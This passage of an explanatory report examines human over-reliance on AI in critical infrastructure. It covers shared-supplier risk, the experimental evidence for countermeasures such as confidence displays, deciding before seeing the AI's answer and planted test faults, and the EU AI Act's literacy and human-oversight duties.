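Published findings do not trace any of the three main November outages to over-reliance on AI. The best-documented infrastructure failures that involve over-reliance, such as the 2003 blackout and the grounding of the Royal Majesty, happened with conventional automation. Ibrahim and colleagues' count of over-reliance incidents covers AI of every kind, so it cannot give a rate for infrastructure.

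Even a clean record would be only moderately reassuring. Suppose 200 utilities use AI in their control rooms for a year and nobody traces a serious failure to over-reliance on it. If investigators recognize every such failure, the upper limit on the rate is about 1.5% per utility per year, with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. If they recognize only one in three, the limit rises to 4.5%, or as many as nine failures a year among the 200.

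Investigators could easily miss AI's role. To show over-reliance, they need to know what the AI recommended, what else the operator could see and whether the operator looked at it. The 2003 investigators had phone transcripts and server records. An engineer who uses a personal phone to ask a chatbot about a valve may leave no record for investigators. The agencies advise utilities to log AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which would make the AI's role much easier to reconstruct.

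Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are monitoring their plants' networks. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in the warning. Still, a company with little record of what its systems did will struggle to explain a failure, whether or not AI was involved.

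### When many services depend on one supplier

So far, each of these failures has started in one organization. If many utilities use the same AI model, they can all make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose 20 neighboring utilities lend each other spare power and can cope as long as no more than three have badly wrong demand forecasts on the same day. If they use separate models that each fail independently on 1% of days, four or more will have bad forecasts on the same day about once in 64 years. If all 20 use one model that fails on 1% of days, they will all be short of power three or four times a year, even though the average utility has no more bad forecasts than it would with separate models.

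The shared model might also be much better than the separate ones. If it fails on only 0.2% of days, each utility will have a fifth as many bad forecasts as it had with its own model. But all 20 will fail together about once every 16 months. Sharing the better model makes sense if a failure everywhere is about 20 times as bad as a failure in one place. If a regional blackout is far worse than that, because no neighboring utility can help, sharing may not make sense.

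Real systems fall between these extremes. Separate models may make similar errors if their developers trained them on similar data, while utilities that use the same model may see different errors because their local weather differs. A shared supplier can also pool records from many sites, notice a rare fault that no single utility would recognize, and correct it for everyone. But an update that introduces an error will also reach everyone, and operators may go on trusting the model because the previous version worked well.

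Much of the policy debate is about attacks and outages rather than wrong answers. *The Invisible Backbone*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for the US government to recognize the AI sector as critical infrastructure. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarizes the group's argument that a single attack on the companies, models and data centers behind AI could have cascading effects across several industries. AI Imperative 2030's *Securing the Stack* (2026) raises a similar concern about disruptions at data centers.

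How far such a failure would spread depends on what each service can do without the model. An outage at the AI supplier would only delay some paperwork at a water utility that uses AI to draft reports, but it would leave nobody watching the pumps at a utility that has replaced its night operators with an AI agent. The agencies therefore suggest asking vendors whether their products can run on site or without a continuous internet connection.

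The Chase outage is a small example of how a failure at one organization can affect others. Lichtenberg reports that customers of three other large banks noticed delays in transactions involving Chase. Failures in electricity and AI could affect each other more seriously. Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure increasingly needs AI, while AI needs data centers, power, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator's restoration plan relied on a model in a data center that had lost power, staff would have to restore the data center's supply without the model's help.

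## Which countermeasures work

A utility that depends on an AI model can still change what its staff know about the model, what they see when it gives advice, and how often they do the job without it. These measures should help staff catch more of the model's mistakes without making them reject too many of its correct answers.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A new display cuts the share of wrong recommendations that staff accept from 40% to 25%, which prevents 15 errors. But it also makes staff more suspicious of the 900 correct recommendations, and the share they replace with a wrong answer rises from 2% to 5%, which adds 27 errors. The display reduces over-reliance but causes 12 more errors overall. An experiment that reports only the first effect can't show whether a countermeasure improves the service.

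### Teaching people about AI

AI literacy courses teach what AI systems can do and how they fail, in the hope that someone who knows a chatbot can invent a valve's pressure rating will look the rating up. There is little direct evidence that this happens. Qazi and colleagues' trial of doctors with AI training doesn't provide any, because it had no untrained group to compare them with.

In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions* (2022), Chiang and Yin compared people who took a short tutorial with people who didn't, as both groups made decisions with a model's help. The tutorial helped some people rely on the model more appropriately, especially those who were good at the task themselves, probably because knowing that a model can be wrong is more useful to people who can spot its mistakes.

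A little knowledge of AI might do harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI leaned slightly toward algorithm aversion. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, and leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn did not train the participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a one-hour course could plausibly move a worker from the least experienced group into the one that showed automation bias.

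Telling people how often a system errs is cheaper than a course, but its effects are also modest. In the image experiment described earlier, a warning that the AI could err barely reduced errors. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust, but the effect depends on the accuracy they then observe. Operators who work with a system for months will see for themselves how accurate it is, so a figure from the first day of training may not affect their trust for long. The error rate is probably more useful to the manager who decides how often staff must check the system.

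Knowledge changes what people say more reliably than what they do. The pilots who acted on the false fire warning gave the right answer when asked about it later. There are exceptions, such as the explanation that led Skitka's students to follow fewer wrong directives.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures works better than hearing about them. The 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

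Participants who had seen failures later checked significantly more of the necessary readings, which is better evidence than questionnaire answers. Those who checked less were also more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, though not all of them did. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it provides little evidence of how far the training reduces such errors.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Months of correct diagnoses may weaken it. Trainees may learn to expect only the failures they have seen, so someone who has seen an aid identify the wrong valve may not be ready for one that gives no diagnosis.

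The main drawback of the training is the simulator time it takes, but it could also cause under-reliance. If an aid fails in three of 20 training exercises, trainees see a failure rate of 15%, when the real rate may be 1%. Instructors should give them the true rate and include cases where overriding the aid would be a mistake.

### Showing how confident the machine is

A confidence display is meant to help staff spend limited checking time on the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and staff have time to check 100. Checking at random finds about five errors. If the 100 recommendations with the lowest confidence scores include 60% of the errors, checking those finds 30.

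The benefit depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is still a weakness of recent AI agents. Ibrahim and colleagues add that reliable uncertainty estimates remain harder to compute for language models than for older predictive models. Even with a good display, some confident answers will be wrong. In this example, 20 of the 900 unchecked recommendations are wrong, and staff may now be less alert to them.

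In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

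In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in a model, but that this alone was not enough to improve their decisions. To decide better, the person also has to know something the model doesn't. If a model and a doctor are both unsure whether a scan shows a tumor, a low confidence score won't tell the doctor the answer. It could still prompt the doctor to order another test, which most experiments don't allow.

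The strongest medical result so far comes from the 2026 trial that gave doctors traffic-light ratings of ChatGPT's advice. Other models produced the ratings, so this approach takes extra computing and would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

### Explanations

A plausible explanation can make an AI's wrong answer more convincing, even though explanations are meant to let people judge the reasons as well as the answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three sets of decisions. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the joint performance of people and AI.

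*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, similarly found that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Very technical or overly simple explanations can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations. It also treated complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, which makes it less useful for choosing a remedy for one of them.

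Explanations reduce over-reliance more when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Highlighting the suggested route lets a person check whether it runs through a wall, which takes much less effort than solving a hard maze. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake.

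The checking rule predicts this. If an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and an error costs $1,000, a check that catches every error saves $20 on average. People who weigh costs will skip a check that takes $50 worth of their time but make one that takes $5 worth.

Romeo and Conti also conclude that people are less complacent about wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verification. This is consistent with the maze experiments, because people are more willing to make that effort when a good explanation reduces how much of it the task demands. A hospital could, for example, have a language model link each sentence of a discharge summary to the line in the patient's notes that supports it. A nurse could then check a drug dose in seconds. The links would not reveal anything the model had left out, because they would cover only what is in the summary.

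### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Control room operators often need to know what the automation is doing now rather than why it gave a particular answer. Designers call this automation transparency, a confusing term because "transparency" has two opposite meanings. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes "seeing into" automation, where the operator can observe its workings, from "seeing through" it, where it runs unnoticed in the background.

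Their example of the second kind is MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Emails between its developers and the regulator show that they intended it to be invisible to pilots. MCAS played a central part in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The crashes are a strong reason not to hide automation that can take control, but they don't show that a display would have saved either aircraft.

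Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report the best test of whether operators perform better when they can see what automation is doing. They ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of automation that acts on single components, such as an interlock that blocks a valve from opening, and the crews' performance appeared to improve. In the third, dedicated displays showed the activity of automation that carried out whole operating procedures, and the experiment did not find the same benefits.

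One possible reason is that an interlock has only a few states, so an operator can understand it at a glance. A procedure has many steps, and following them on a display may take nearly as much attention as carrying them out. But the third experiment also used different displays, so the type of automation may not be the only cause. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit.

AI agents are more like procedure automation than an interlock. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that transparency will help with this kind of automation. This gives buyers reason to doubt that an activity log will keep a supervisor aware of what the agent is doing. Programmers, at least, seldom read such logs unprompted.

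Tests of the most ambitious transparency framework, developed in US military research, have also had mixed results. Skraaning and colleagues found that the framework sometimes improved task performance as predicted and sometimes didn't. Effects on workload were mostly weak. One experiment found small gains in situation awareness and another found none. The experiments also put different information on displays that were supposed to be equally transparent, so they offer little guidance on what a good display should contain.

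### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Each withheld the advice at first, because people can't anchor on an answer they haven't seen. One had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only if they asked. With 199 participants, these designs together reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but did not eliminate it.

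Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an employer who lets staff choose their own interface will probably lose much of the benefit. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, although Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who don't enjoy it are more prone to over-reliance. The main result pools three designs, so it doesn't show how much deciding first helps on its own.

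In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested how the order of decisions affected 19 veterinary radiologists using AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to a reading may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Deciding first may therefore lead people to anchor on their own judgment instead of the AI's, which is an improvement only if they are good enough at the task.

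Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also takes time. If a doctor needs five minutes to reach a diagnosis and one to compare it with the AI's, each case takes six minutes and the AI saves no time. A hospital could reserve the method for cases where a wrong answer would be especially harmful, or use it on a random tenth of cases to keep its doctors in practice. The method doesn't help when a monitor stays silent, because there is no answer to withhold.

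### Planting test faults

Airport security systems can insert a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. They then display a message that the weapon was a test, whether or not the screener flagged the bag. This addresses the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear, because screeners who see weapons regularly have a reason to keep looking for them.

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tested remedies for this effect in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Several attempts to make searchers less reluctant to report rare targets failed, but a short burst of searches with many targets and full feedback worked. People then stayed more willing to report targets when targets became rare and feedback stopped. The experiment used laboratory volunteers. It is much harder to show that planted images help screeners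 find real weapons, because real weapons are so rare.

The method need not add much work. For the weld inspector from an earlier example, who had to find five faulty welds among 9,905, adding 200 images of faulty welds would raise the share of faults from about one in 2,000 to one in 50 and increase the workload by 2%.

Planted faults also directly measure how well people check, which few other countermeasures do. If the inspector catches 170 of the 200 planted faults, the company can be 95% confident that the true detection rate for such faults is between about 79% and 90%. It could not calculate this rate from the five real faults, because nobody would know about the ones the inspector missed.

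The result of a planted-fault test applies only to faults like the planted ones. If test images come from an old library, inspectors may learn to recognize its images and still miss a new kind of crack. Tests can also be dangerous. A false reading in a control room could distract operators from a real emergency, and a planted error in a drug order could reach a patient. The system has to reveal each test before anyone acts on it, and supervisors need a way to suspend testing when the plant is in trouble.

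### Returning control to the operator

An automated system can return a task to manual control from time to time so that the operator has to look at it again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with much the same engine-monitoring task as the 1993 experiment. For the first 40 minutes, participants detected few of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures than people whose automation had run throughout, and the benefit lasted for the remaining 40 minutes or so of the experiment.

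Ten minutes of manual work is little effort for 40 minutes of better monitoring. But the experiment used a simple task with frequent failures, so we can't tell from it whether one manual hour a week would help someone who watches a pump that fails once a year. Each handover also carries a risk, so a utility would want to schedule handovers for quiet periods with enough staff on hand.

#### Scheduled manual operation

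Longer periods of manual work are meant to preserve skill rather than attention. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The allied cybersecurity agencies also want infrastructure staff to keep their manual skills.

The general evidence that unused skills fade is strong. *Factors that influence skill decay and retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled earlier research and found that performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. An average performer would drop to roughly the level of the bottom 8% of people who had just been trained. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, which fits the results from airline pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator. Manual practice should therefore include diagnosing faults and deciding what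 to do, because people forget these skills more than they forget how to operate the controls.

The amount of practice needed is much less certain. If AI caused the fall in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate, doing some of the work without AI does not always protect performance. Practice with feedback might work better, because a doctor who misses a growth without AI rarely finds out.

Operators also need enough manual shifts for everyone to practice regularly. If a water plant with 12 operators runs by hand for one shift a month, with one operator at the controls, each operator gets one turn a year. Giving everyone a turn every three months would take four manual shifts a month, and the plant might waste some energy or chemicals during each. A simulator avoids that waste, but operators can practice only the situations its designers included.

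### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes some of these measures legal duties. It divides these duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, the organizations that use those systems.

#### AI literacy under Article 4

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty from July 27, 2026. Organizations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to its preamble, the old duty did not suit every organization and placed an extra burden on smaller ones.

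*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the AI literacy duty covers every sector and includes ordinary chatbots. The duty doesn't require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The regulator recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organization's duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

Because the evidence for general courses is weak, the change may not reduce safety much. But it also lets employers comply without finding out whether a course taught anyone anything, which is difficult to measure in any case. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the think tank Interface, cites a review which found that the existing validated tests were built for students and the general public, and that few had gone through more than basic validation. Interface therefore wants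 better measurement before anyone introduces certificates. For people who oversee high-risk systems, it proposes a documented assessment of competence at least once a year. An assessment with planted errors would be much better than a quiz, because the pilots in the fire experiment would have passed a quiz.

#### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, and only those systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, marks no changes to the article's wording.

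*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) says that the Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that automation bias is the only one it names. The paper also points out that Article 14 places the duty to address this bias on providers, although deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read Article 26 as a duty to address automation bias too, even though it doesn't mention the bias.

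#### Which infrastructure systems it covers

The act can classify AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of utilities such as water and gas. The classification therefore depends on the definition of a safety component, which the 2026 amendment narrowed.

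A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance does not have one. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if nobody intended it as a safety measure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment kept this rule.

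Over-reliance can blur this distinction. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that predicts pump failures to cut maintenance costs. As long as engineers still inspect the pumps, a missed prediction does little harm. If the utility later stops the inspections because the tool has worked well, a missed prediction could cut off a hospital's water. The provider sets the tool's intended purpose at the start, but the deployer's later decisions make people's safety depend on it. The European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for classifying such systems until June 23, 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

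#### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Article 14 is not yet in force for any of these systems. The European Union moved the date for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the new date is August 2, 2028. The EU said it delayed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

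Many systems will be exempt from the duty for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterward without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to sell at least one unit by late 2027 and then leave the design alone. It may be unclear when retraining counts as a significant change. According to Orrick, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, a deadline that may apply to some publicly run utilities.

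#### Can a law require awareness?

Critics can object that Article 14 relies on awareness, which experiments show to be ineffective. Instructions to verify did not help Skitka's students, and the warning in the image experiment barely helped. Awareness is also a state of mind, so regulators would struggle to prove that it was missing. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to put a notice in the manual.

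They reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so courts should read it as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely, and a notice that has no such effect would not be enough. This is a sensible reading of the text, which also requires practical means of interpreting and overriding the system. But no court can have applied the article to a high-risk system yet, and a narrower reading would cost providers less.

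Even on the stronger reading, the duty would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision rarely proves bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check decision time stamps for signs of inattention. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would provide better evidence. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, their detection rate for such errors is probably between 45% and 74%, and a regulator could compare that with what the provider promised.

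Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of overcorrection. Because the law mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, providers may design systems that encourage people to reject good advice. A regulator should therefore check both how often reviewers accept the system's advice when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

### The evidence for each measure

These ratings reflect how well experiments have shown that a measure changes what people do, rather than what they know or say.

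| Measure | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy teaching | Wrong beliefs about AI | Weak; a tutorial helped some people |
| Warnings and stated error rates | Overestimating reliability | Weak; small effects on behavior |
| Experiencing failures in training | Complacency | Moderate; more checking in one small experiment |
| Confidence displays | Automation bias | Moderate, if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
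| Explanations | Automation bias | Mixed; better when they make checking cheap |
| Displays of what automation is doing | Loss of situation awareness | Moderate for single components; no benefit found for procedures |
| Deciding first | Automation bias | Moderate for reducing over-reliance; weak for overall accuracy |
| Planted test faults | Missing rare faults | Moderate in the laboratory; weak for real faults at work |
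| Returning control at intervals | Complacency | Moderate; one simulation, with benefits lasting about 40 minutes |
| Scheduled manual operation | Loss of skill | Strong that unused skills fade; weak on how much practice is enough |
| Legal duty to enable awareness | Automation bias | None yet; the duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest |
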